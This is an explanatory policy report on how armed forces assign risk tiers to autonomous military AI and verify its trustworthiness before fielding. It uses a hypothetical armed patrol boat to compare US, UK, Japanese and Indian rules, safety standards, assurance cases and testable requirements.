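# Specifying and Verifying Trust in Autonomous Military AI Before Fielding, by Risk Tier

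## What it means to trust an autonomous military system

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out part of a military task, such as steering, searching, identifying a target or firing, without a person directing it at that moment. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, including homing torpedoes and ship-mounted guns that fire on incoming missiles faster than a crew could. Many newer systems depend on machine learning, in which developers fit software to examples instead of writing out its rules, so nobody can tell from the code what the system will do in a new situation. Before fielding such a system, officials must decide what it must do, what it must never do, and how much evidence they need given the harm it could cause. Specialists call the work of gathering and judging that evidence TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

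In a hypothetical case, a navy wants an uncrewed patrol boat, fitted with radar, cameras and a gun, to guard a supply ship at anchor. The boat has three functions. It navigates home by itself at the end of a patrol. It identifies vessels that look hostile and recommends them as targets to an operator ashore, who decides whether to fire. When a commander declares a zone of water around the ship, the boat also engages attacking boats inside that zone without further approval. All three functions use the same hull and sensors, but the harm they could cause differs greatly. A navigation fault might cause a collision. The operator may still catch a bad recommendation. An error inside the declared zone could kill a fishing crew before anyone has checked the target.

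### Trust, trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system when failure would do harm. Trustworthiness is the set of properties in the system that justify that reliance. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) makes the same distinction, describing trust as an attitude that people hold under uncertainty and within a particular context, and trustworthiness between people as a combination of ability, benevolence and integrity. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card made with the defence research laboratory Dstl, borrows a definition from organisational research in which trust is an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects good behaviour from another. If the captain of the supply ship moves the lookouts away from the side that the patrol boat covers, the captain has accepted that vulnerability,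 whether or not the boat is trustworthy.

Trust is calibrated when reliance matches what the system can do under current conditions. The definition includes conditions because the right amount of reliance can change within a day. For example, an operator may be right to rely on the boat's recommendations at noon in open water but wrong to do so at dusk among a returning fishing fleet.

Over-trust has killed people. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and acted on the classification.

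A civil accident gives the clearest example of the opposite error, trusting an automated system too little. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The passenger jet's automatic collision-avoidance system correctly instructed its pilots to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. The jets collided, killing 71 people. It would be unfair to blame only the pilots' attitude, because the aviation rules of the time were partly contradictory about which instruction took priority, and nobody had given the pilots a settled reason to follow the system over the controller.

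Military evidence on under-trust is thinner. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) judged trust in such systems to be underdeveloped among the armed forces and called the subject significantly under-researched. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that better performance alone will not produce an appropriate level of trust, because commanders and operators also need training and experience in how to trust, and military organisation and culture must change too. Chateigner's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by examining what each proposed safeguard would have changed in eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025. It found that every safeguard addressed some class of failure, but none was enough alone.

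Raising operators' confidence is therefore a poor goal by itself. A demonstration that makes operators more willing to rely on the boat without improving it makes an accident more likely. It also makes little sense for a navy to ask for a single trust score. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) reports work by Malle and Ullman, who found that the words people use for trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. They call the first two performance trust and the last two moral trust. A boat could be very capable, spotting small craft at long range, but still be unreliable because its camera fails every few evenings. Averaging its capability and reliability would not help the person deciding whether to send it out.

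### Why Roff and Danks think autonomous weapons are hard to trust

People mostly care about performance trust in machines. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that this will not be enough for autonomous weapons. They distinguish two kinds of trust. The first depends only on judging that the trustee is predictable or reliable, and it suits artifacts of every kind. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) repeats their example of a driver who trusts a car to start in the morning without knowing how the engine works. The second, interpersonal trust, depends on understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions, and it can carry over to situations that neither party has seen before.

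Soldiers rely on two kinds of trust, which Roff and Danks distinguish in the slides of a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. One rests on knowing what the trustee will do, and the other on knowing why. Soldiers need only the first for a rifle or a truck. They need both for a comrade, because battlefields change quickly and no training can include every situation. An autonomous weapon fits neither pattern. Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be strongly predictable in the shifting conditions of war, so soldiers cannot trust it as they trust equipment. Nor can they trust it as they trust a comrade, because present methods of buying, training with and deploying weapons give them no way to learn its dispositions. The human vocabulary of beliefs and desires may not describe a machine at all, especially one that learns. The slides describe the result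 as a paradox in which more autonomy brings less trust, at least for systems of the near future.

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gave the example of someone ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. That person does not know in advance how the robot will move through the room or what it will count as hostile. Danks said that to trust the robot in that situation, the person would need to understand what it prioritises and which actions it can take.

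Their slides list three possible remedies: a specialist soldier who acts as the machine's handler, much like a dog handler; training the machine together with its whole unit, beginning with low-stakes missions; and a new development and buying process through which everyone comes to understand the system and its uses. They suspected that all three might be necessary. The British training card recasts the proposals as better operator training, transparent design and continuous assessment, and links each to an expectation already set out in the UK's 2024 policy on dependable military AI. That version is easier for a ministry to adopt, but it omits the handler, whose long acquaintance with one machine was the closest thing on the list to interpersonal trust.

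The argument's scope depends on what "autonomous" means. Roff and Danks had in mind machines that construct plans and respond to shifts in context. A gun that fires on anything fast and incoming also chooses its own targets, but its behaviour can be quite predictable. The patrol boat falls between the two, since it has to tell an attacker from a ferry, which is hard, but does not invent missions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes the related objection that unpredictability affects how, when and where armed forces may use such weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about all of them. The second kind of trust faces a further difficulty. If moral considerations do not influence what technology does, as *Who to Trust, How and Why* holds, the boat may have no values for a sailor to get to know.

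That last objection is weaker against Danks's talk of priorities than against talk of values. Whether the boat's software gives more weight to a vessel's speed or to its heading is an engineering fact, and an operator who knows it can better guess how the software will interpret a lifeboat racing towards the supply ship. Danks's other warning is harder to answer. He said developers are good at building systems that work in particular contexts but less good at building ones that recognise what context they are in. A navy can respond by writing down an operating envelope, meaning the conditions of place, weather, targets, communications and enemy action within which it claims that the boat works, but a person or a system still has to notice when the boat has left it.

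### Classes of weapon by the operator's role

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, which is a simpler test than predictability. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. A June 2026 presidential order called for a revision, but the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, had not published one by early December. The directive's definitions are as follows.

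- A **semi-autonomous weapon system**, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and track potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, time the shot and home in.
- An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
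- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these classes, in order, to the common phrases human "in", "out of" and "on" the loop, and notes that they depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on technological sophistication. A missile with excellent image recognition is semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship it flies at, while a crude gun that fires at whatever crosses its sensor can be autonomous.

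None of the classes covers the patrol boat's voyage home, because navigation involves no target. Recommending targets is semi-autonomous as long as the operator really makes the decision. Engaging boats in the declared zone is autonomous, because under the directive the commander does not select targets merely by drawing the zone. The directive requires a specific target group to be a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, and "attacking boats" is only a general class of targets.

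If a radio link allows someone ashore to call off an attack, the zone function is also operator-supervised. If an enemy jams the link, the boat keeps that classification because the definition depends on how its makers designed it, even though nobody can supervise it while the link is jammed. Just Security argued in July 2026 that people routinely conflate these classes, and doubted that the classes are fine-grained enough for different kinds of target group and for new platforms that use AI in new ways.

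### Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability

A weapon's class depends on who selects the target, not on how good the weapon is. US policy has newer terms for judging the latter. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires AI across the national security agencies to have four properties and defines each one. The right-hand column applies them to the boat.

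| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions | In the weather and traffic its buyers specified, the boat gets home patrol after patrol without striking anything |
| Robustness | Ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | In thicker fog than anyone planned for, the boat still tells a ferry from an attacker, or holds its fire |
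| Steerability | Ability to shape the system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Developers can make the targeting software put sparing civilian craft ahead of stopping every attacker |
| Controllability | Ability to monitor operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | The operator can see which vessel the boat is tracking in the zone, and can stop the gun in time |

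Reliability covers only a specified list of conditions, while robustness extends to conditions outside that list. A faultless summer of patrols is therefore weak evidence of how the boat will perform in a winter gale. "Without failure" also needs a definition. The Department of Defense includes failures caused by human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys, as well as those caused by broken parts or bad code, so the boat has failed if its operator misreads a confusing display, even though every component worked. The department adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements (uses of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target) to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, so a boat that never fires would not qualify.

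The properties can also conflict. Engineers might program the boat to cease fire whenever it loses contact with the shore. This protects bystanders and keeps a person in control, but it also lets any attacker with a jammer disarm the boat. Danks made the same point about off buttons, which an adversary will try hard to push. He preferred that a human make a go/no-go decision before the mission begins, knowing that recall may be impossible afterwards. Steerability is only as good as the objectives the boat is given, since a perfectly steerable boat would pursue an unlawful objective just as reliably as a lawful one. The memorandum lists compliance with the law as a separate requirement.

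### Testing, judging and deciding

Checking the boat for these properties involves several separate tasks, often done by different people. Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. A system can meet its specification and still be unsuited to its purpose. Suppose the specification requires the boat to treat any small craft approaching the supply ship at more than 25 knots as an attacker. Engineers can verify that the software does this. Validation would reveal that the boat also treats as attackers the harbour's pilot launches, which approach ships at speed every day.

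Testing and evaluation are ways to answer both questions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes testing as generating data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation as judging those data against stated criteria. A log of the boat's responses to sixty approaching vessels is a test result. Concluding that four wrong responses are too many is an evaluation, which requires a criterion.

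Fielding a system, meaning releasing it to units for operational use, is a separate decision. The authority that makes it, typically outside the test organisation, weighs the evaluation together with operational need, cost and schedule. An admiral might reasonably field a mediocre boat because the supply ship would otherwise have no protection, but the boat would still be mediocre. Under Directive 3000.09, placing a weapon into operational use counts as fielding under any buying procedure, including a prototyping project, so calling the boat a prototype does not avoid the decision.

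An assurance case connects the test data to the decision. It is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Richard and colleagues divide it into three parts, which a small claim about the boat can illustrate.

**Claim.** When the boat loses its radio link to the operator, it locks its gun within five seconds.

**Evidence.** On a test range, engineers switch off the shore transmitter 200 times. The gun locks within five seconds every time.

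The boats the navy will field carry the same radio and software as the boat on the range. The trials included losses of contact mid-engagement. Losing the link in combat is like losing it when an engineer turns off a transmitter.

The last step is weak. A jammer may let fragments of signal through, or an enemy may imitate the shore station, so that the boat registers a live link when the operator has lost all control. The two hundred clean results don't show what would happen in either case. Richard and colleagues warn that when claims and evidence both exist but nobody examines the reasoning between them, they create only an appearance of assurance. Confidence is also baseless when claims have no evidence, and data collected without a claim to support satisfy a procedure but inform nobody. The engineers can either return to the range to test with jammers and false signals, or narrow the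 claim to a complete loss of signal and tell the operators not to count on the gun to lock under jamming.

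## How risk tiers are assigned

Armed forces sort systems, or single functions within them, into risk tiers based on the harm they could cause. The tier determines the evidence and approval that the system or function needs. For example, two hundred trials of a gun lock without a failure might be enough for a boat that fires flares but far too few for one that fires live rounds.

There is no common scale for assigning risk tiers. The main US safety standard grades software by how badly a failure could hurt someone and how directly the software controls the hardware, and a higher grade requires more engineering work. British policy grades projects by ethical risk, and a higher grade requires a more senior official to make the decision. US weapons policy has only two tiers, separated mostly by who picks the target. The same function can therefore be in the top tier of one scheme and outside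 the scope of another.

### Severity and control in the US safety standard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the standard that US programmes use to find and reduce hazards in anything from ammunition to software. Engineers judge how bad an accident from each hazard could be, using four categories:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
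- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that could put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

For most hazards, they then combine severity with probability. A hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if an accident is likely at some time in the item's life, and a serious risk if an accident is unlikely but possible. If the odds are below about one in a million, it is a medium risk. The hazard no longer receives a risk level only if it is removed altogether, and training and warnings do not count as removal.

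This method works badly for software. Engineers can count how often a type of pump fails, but most software serves a single application and has no comparable failure record. The standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has over dangerous hardware.

| Level of control | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in safely before an accident |
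| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent an accident |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident |
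| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety-related information |

"Semi-autonomous" can mislead here because Directive 3000.09 and the standard use it differently. In the directive, the term depends on who selects the target, not on whether there is time to intervene. A gun that selects its own targets while an operator watches could therefore be autonomous under the directive but semi-autonomous under the standard.

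Severity and control together give the software criticality index, on which 1 is the most demanding grade.

| Level of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index number sets a minimum level of rigour, meaning the amount and strictness of engineering and test work.

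| Index | Minimum work | Risk on record if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Run safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the classification | None |

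A programme can skip the work, but its manager must then record the risk in the right-hand column and either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for someone with the authority to accept that risk. For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. The index therefore sets how thoroughly engineers must examine the software before anyone can estimate how dangerous it is.

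The matrix classes an accident that kills one person and an accident that kills fifty as equally catastrophic, so the index cannot rank two lethal functions by how many people they might kill. The step from index 2 to index 1 adds analysis of the code, which is very useful for hand-written software but much less so for a trained network. The biggest reduction in work is in the bottom row, where a judgement that software has no safety impact removes all the safety work, however severe the hazard.

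Change 1 amended the standard on 27 September 2023, and a GlobalSpec catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as the current version. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, by two Pentagon engineering officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), describes the additions. The standard now defines civilian harm, and programmes must identify requirements for reducing it and pass them on to subcontractors. DeLuca and Vega do not list any change to the matrix.

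A larger revision of the standard may come. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a joint working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The group had not yet decided whether to recommend revising it as MIL-STD-882F or replacing some or all of it with non-government standards.

### Approval by residual risk in the United Kingdom

MIL-STD-882E specifies the work and leaves the choice of approving official to other rules. British policy does roughly the reverse. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies across the ministry, to personnel software as well as weapons. Each project must assess its ethical risk at the start and again whenever a material change might alter it. Assessors choose one of five ratings based on impact and likelihood combined.

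| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that oversee requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that runs the project, such as a single service, which may delegate the decision |

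Under JSP 936, a cheap project can go to a central committee or a minister because of its ethical risk, even if it falls below the ministry's other approval thresholds, which depend on matters such as financial risk. AI that produces kinetic effects, such as firing a gun, merits special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. These projects must go to the ministry's central AI policy unit if their ethical risk is high enough to need top-level ownership.

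The tier depends on residual risk, which JSP 936 defines as the severity of a risk if its controls are in place and working as intended. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls. A gun that picks its own targets near civilian shipping might well rate as critical without controls. If the designers add a stop button, a fixed zone boundary and a ban on firing at slow vessels, the project team might lower the rating to major, and the Second Permanent Secretary would no longer have to approve the gun. But the team would have lowered the rating partly because of the stop button, which an enemy can disable by jamming the radio link.

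Using residual risk still gives designers a reason to improve safeguards. If inherent risk decided the approval route, every armed system would go to the highest approval level, however well its designers had contained the risk. A project could keep that incentive and present both ratings side by side, so that the approving official could see from the gap between them how much depends on the controls.

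The rating also does not specify how much evidence is enough. JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to match the reliance placed on it, but provides no scale of dependability. A severe rating therefore determines who signs, but not how many trials that person should expect to see. The cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The *JSP 936* card, from the same British training set as the card on trust, adds that the ethical risk assessment toolkit is not publicly available, so outsiders cannot easily check how assessors distinguish major from severe.

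In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 report, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow systematically examined the requirements of JSP 936. *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, from PulseAugur, summarises their findings. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction, and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability to work well. Because they interpreted the text of the directive, their findings show where a project is likely to get stuck but not how often projects do.

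Each component of the ministry has nominated a senior officer responsible for AI, according to MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). But in January 2026 CETaS, a British research centre on emerging technology and security, judged that UK defence and security organisations lacked the in-house knowledge and staff to carry out AI assurance at scale.

### Two-tier rules in the United States and Japan

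Directive 3000.09 amounts to a rule with two tiers. A weapon in the upper tier needs senior review, which is approval by top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need. A weapon in the lower tier goes through the ordinary approval process alone. Nobody scores severity or likelihood. An autonomous weapon system goes to review by default, and the directive exempts four groups:

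- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they work as autonomous weapons. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed platform, its designers must ensure that it does not start choosing its own targets when it loses communications.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed installation from a fixed position, or a crewed platform from on board, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. They may select only materiel as targets, not people.
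- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The directive's exemption for local defence covers ship-mounted anti-missile guns, even though they are lethal. Whether a weapon needs review therefore depends on how narrow its task is and whether an operator can step in, as well as on how dangerous it is.

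The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines or cyber capabilities. An unarmed reconnaissance drone that supplies a false target location can contribute to as many deaths as a faulty gun, but its makers would have to use other rules to assign it a risk tier.

Japan's defence ministry made a similar distinction in a June 2025 guideline on AI in defence equipment, but applies it earlier, at the research and development stage. The ministry classes equipment as high or low risk according to whether the AI influences its destructive force. High-risk projects face a legal and policy review as well as a technical one, and the ministry will not develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. The Japanese test is broader than the American one because software that only recommends targets could influence destructive force and count as high risk, whereas the US directive exempts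 a weapon whose operator selects the targets.

India's armed forces took a different approach in October 2024 with the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Evaluators can use these to decide what to look for in a system, but the principles alone do not place payroll software and an armed boat in different tiers. A programme also needs a measure of harm to decide how strictly to apply each principle.

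### Grading the strength of the claim

All the schemes so far grade the harm or the type of weapon. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robotics survey, proposes six levels for grading how well the evidence supports a claim that a machine is trustworthy. The survey covers robots in general, including those in warehouses and factories, and the levels are intended for analysis, not certification.

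| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within hard physical limits, under continuous human supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over in time |
| T3 | A complete task under specified and validated conditions, including recognising when to stop or ask for help |
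| T4 | Several tasks within a validated domain, handling foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that stays justified as tasks, software and conditions change, because a managed process keeps checking it |

Assessors assign a level based on capability, safety, system engineering, evidence and governance in use. The level cannot be higher than the weakest safety-relevant area allows, so excellent target recognition cannot make up for a missing fallback. A level applies to a particular machine doing a particular task under particular conditions, and it can fall if monitoring stops or the evidence goes out of date.

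This scale runs in the opposite direction to a risk rating, since a higher number means stronger support for trust. The two scales are most useful together, because a function's risk tier can set the level of support it needs. If the patrol boat locks its gun whenever the radio link fails, T3 might be enough for the zone function, since the boat stops when its conditions no longer hold. If the navy wants the boat to keep firing under jamming, the function needs something closer to T4, because nobody ashore can help. The survey leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field, so a navy would still have to decide what evidence is sufficient for either level.

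### Where the patrol boat falls

The boat's three functions come out very differently under the US safety standard and the US weapons directive.

| Function | MIL-STD-882E | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating home | Index 1, if a collision could kill someone | No senior review, because there is no target |
| Recommending targets | Index 2 if the operator has independent safeguards; arguably 1 or 3 without them | Exempt, but only on a boat with no autonomous firing mode |
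| Engaging boats in the zone | Index 1 | Senior review |

MIL-STD-882E and the directive disagree most sharply over navigation. The directive does not cover steering. Under MIL-STD-882E, a collision with a small sailing boat is catastrophic because it could kill someone, and the level of control is autonomous because the software steers. Fitting a separate collision sensor that cuts the engine would lower the level of control to semi-autonomous, but the standard assigns software criticality index 1 to both levels when someone could die.

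Neither result is a mistake, because the standard covers accidents of every kind and the directive covers delegating decisions about force. A navy that relied on the directive alone might send the zone function to the Pentagon's top officials and never examine the steering closely. If it relied on the standard alone, it would give the same index to a steering fault and a decision to fire on a crew.

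Target recommendation is hard to place even within MIL-STD-882E. The software informs a critical decision, which suggests level 3 and index 2. But level 3 also requires several independent safeguards, and an operator who sees only the boat's own camera and radar may not have them. A cautious engineer could choose level 2, which gives index 1. A less cautious engineer could argue for level 4 because the operator can avoid an accident by not firing, which requires no action. Level 4 would give index 3 and remove the analysis of design and code.

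The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. The boat has one, so the gun does not qualify, even though an operator approves most of its shots. The exemptions for defensive weapons do not fit easily either. The supply ship has a crew and the gun is not on board, so the gun provides neither on-board defence of a crewed vessel nor defence of an uncrewed one. The navy would have a much better case for an exemption if the boat fired only to protect itself, under an operator's supervision. Even then, it could face an argument over whether a speedboat with four people in it counts as materiel.

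### Guesswork and self-grading

Most of these grades rest on judgement, which is much less of a problem for severity than for likelihood. Nobody needs a precise model to see that a gun near fishing boats could kill someone, and the severity categories are broad enough to absorb large errors in cost or injury estimates. Likelihood, which JSP 936 includes in its rating, is harder to judge. A new system that learns from data has no long accident record, and its first months of use may not show how it will perform against an enemy who is trying to fool it. For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces the likelihood estimate with a judgement about how much control the software has. Reasonable people could still differ by two grades, as the target recommender shows.

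They may also have a reason to differ in one direction. A lower index saves a programme money and time, and a lower British rating keeps the decision inside the organisation that wants the system. This motive does not show that anyone has acted on it. Labels can also change without bad faith. US Air Force rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, which tests aircraft and engines, relabel a "serious" risk under MIL-STD-882E as "medium" in the complex's own matrix. The complex's commander can accept a high risk without first consulting anyone outside the complex, although two higher safety offices must be told within five working days. The relabelling is explicit in the rules, and MIL-STD-882E permits alternative matrices that have formal approval. Still, an official elsewhere who saw only the word "medium" could easily underestimate the risk.

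Both countries have partial remedies. The United States requires users, who will have to live with the system, to agree to high and serious risks. In Britain, the ministry's main organisations must give the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check. Neither measure involves an outsider when the team first chooses a grade, which is when a recommender is classed as index 2 or index 3. An independent grader would help, if armed forces could find enough qualified people.

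A rule based on design facts, like the US directive's, is harder to manipulate than a score because an official can check whether a weapon has an autonomous mode without estimating anything. But designers can still design a weapon to qualify for an exemption. If they add an operator who has three seconds to approve each target and almost never refuses, the boat looks semi-autonomous on paper while the software effectively makes most of the choices.

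### Who bears the harm

A single rating can also hide that some people benefit from a weapon while others bear the risk. In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) draw on car safety and separate three kinds of risk in defence systems. For the patrol boat, these are the danger to fishing crews and other people it is not meant to harm, the intended danger to attackers, and the danger that attackers pose to the supply ship. They argue that engineers should reduce unintended harm as they would in a civilian product. Reducing intended harm in the same way would defeat the weapon's purpose, so they leave it to military decisions under the law of armed conflict. The threat from attackers must also be weighed, because without it there would be little reason to accept the other dangers.

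Braun and colleagues also use "inherent risk" differently from JSP 936, in which the MOD uses the term for the risk before controls. They use it for the risk that engineers can treat but never eliminate, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen in an open environment. A residual rating of "minor" therefore does not mean that no danger remains.

Suppose attackers would kill six of the supply ship's sailors in a year without the patrol boat and two with it, but the boat would mistakenly kill one fisherman. The net gain is three lives. An official who looks only at that balance would approve the boat, even though it protects only the sailors and all the new risk falls on the fishing crews. Most of that risk may also come at dusk, when the fleet returns. Braun and colleagues borrow the term "risk subsidy" from Koopman and Widen for this problem, in which a good overall balance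 masks unacceptable behaviour under specific conditions.

The net gain also depends heavily on the threat estimate. If the real threat is only a quarter of the estimate, the boat saves one sailor and kills one fisherman, so there is no net gain. Braun and colleagues consider risks from external threats extremely hard to calculate because they depend on what an adversary will do. The people who estimate the threat may also belong to the armed force that wants the boat.

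Officials still have reason to consider the net balance, because a navy that considered only the danger to fishermen might leave the supply ship undefended, and its sailors' lives count too. JSP 936 helps by requiring projects to identify everyone the AI affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the effect on each group. But the approval table then uses one overall rating. A project could preserve the detail by setting a limit on harm to each group that no benefit to another group can offset. For example, the navy might refuse to use the zone function at dusk during the fishing season, whatever the yearly total.

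### When a function's use changes

A tier describes a function in a particular use, and commanders may change that use. Suppose the navy moves the boat from an empty anchorage to a harbour mouth with a ferry every ten minutes. The chance of killing a bystander rises sharply, so the British rating should rise too. The MIL-STD-882E index stays at 1, because the worst accident was already catastrophic and the software has the same control as before. Engineers would have to identify the higher risk in the rest of their hazard analysis, which the standard requires them to keep up to date after fielding.

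Staffing can also change a tier, even if the software stays the same. One operator with a good independent radar picture may provide a real check on the boat's recommendations. If the navy gives the same operator eight boats to watch, that check weakens and the recommender may no longer qualify for level 3, which would move its index from 2 to 1. Wartime can have the opposite effect. Braun and colleagues point out that the risk people tolerate depends strongly on place and circumstances, so a system that was unacceptable near a harbour in peacetime might become acceptable when the harbour is under missile attack.

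The usual reply is to grade every intended use and grade again when the use changes. JSP 936 requires an impact assessment for every mode and level of autonomy. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. That is sensible, but someone has to decide what "substantially" means, and a slow drift in traffic or enemy tactics may never trigger a review.

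Someone must also have agreed to repeat the work. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that JSP 936 requires performance monitoring and continuing assurance whenever a model changes, but that contracts do not yet set out these duties in concrete terms. If the contract does not require the boat's manufacturer to report a change in its recognition software, the navy could keep using a tier that it assigned based on the old software.

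## Turning a risk tier into requirements that can be tested

A risk tier determines how strict the evidence for a function must be, but not what the evidence has to show. Because "trustworthy" is too vague to test, someone must first write a requirement that engineers can test, such as that the patrol boat locks its gun within five seconds of losing its radio link. The navy has to choose the time limit before the trials, because afterwards it could pick one that the boat has already met.

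### The performance standard in Directive 3000.09

US weapons policy offers a starting point. The Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review, to go through enough testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that it:

- functions as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures;
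- completes engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and otherwise ends the engagement or asks the operator for more input;
- is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

Testers can measure some of these words directly. Others mean nothing on a test range until an official has defined them.

| Words in the directive | What a tester can do with them |
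|---|---|
| Time frame and geographic area | Measure them, once a commander has given the limits in minutes and coordinates |
| Ends the engagement or asks the operator | Observe whether the weapon does either |
| Realistic environments | Compare the trials with an agreed list of weather, traffic and sea conditions |
| Adaptive adversaries | Let an opposing team change its tactics during the trials, with stated equipment and time |
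| Intentions of the commander and operator | Check only the intentions that someone wrote down beforehand |
| Sufficient confidence, minimised failures | Nothing, until someone sets an acceptable failure rate and a level of confidence |

"Adaptive" is the hardest part of the requirement to satisfy. A fixed set of decoys tests only the tricks the test team already knew, while a real enemy will study the boat after the navy fields it. An opposing team that can invent new tricks is a better substitute, but the test still measures only how the boat performs against that team, with its budget and few weeks on the range.

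The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it requires testing to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. It contains no figures, so someone still has to turn these requirements into numbers for each programme.

### From a harm to a threshold

Testable requirements are easier to write when they start from a harm instead of a virtue such as "the boat must be ethical". Engineers can test for a specific event, such as the boat firing on a fishing crew. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) sets out categories of risk to consider before handing decisions to a machine. CNA (2021), the US research organisation that published the study, presented it as a way to turn ethics principles into measurable, testable contract obligations.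 It also suggested that commanders use the same risks as a checklist before an operation.

A command-language file from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, lists risk questions such as whether the operator can set a minimum level of confidence below which the machine may not act without approval, whether the machine can recognise an object unlike anything in its training data, and whether the accountable person can disable or recall it. Answering "yes" does not set a requirement, because it doesn't specify how often or how quickly the function must work. The question about unfamiliar objects becomes testable when it is rewritten as a requirement that the boat must label as unknown at least 95% of vessels of types missing from its training images.

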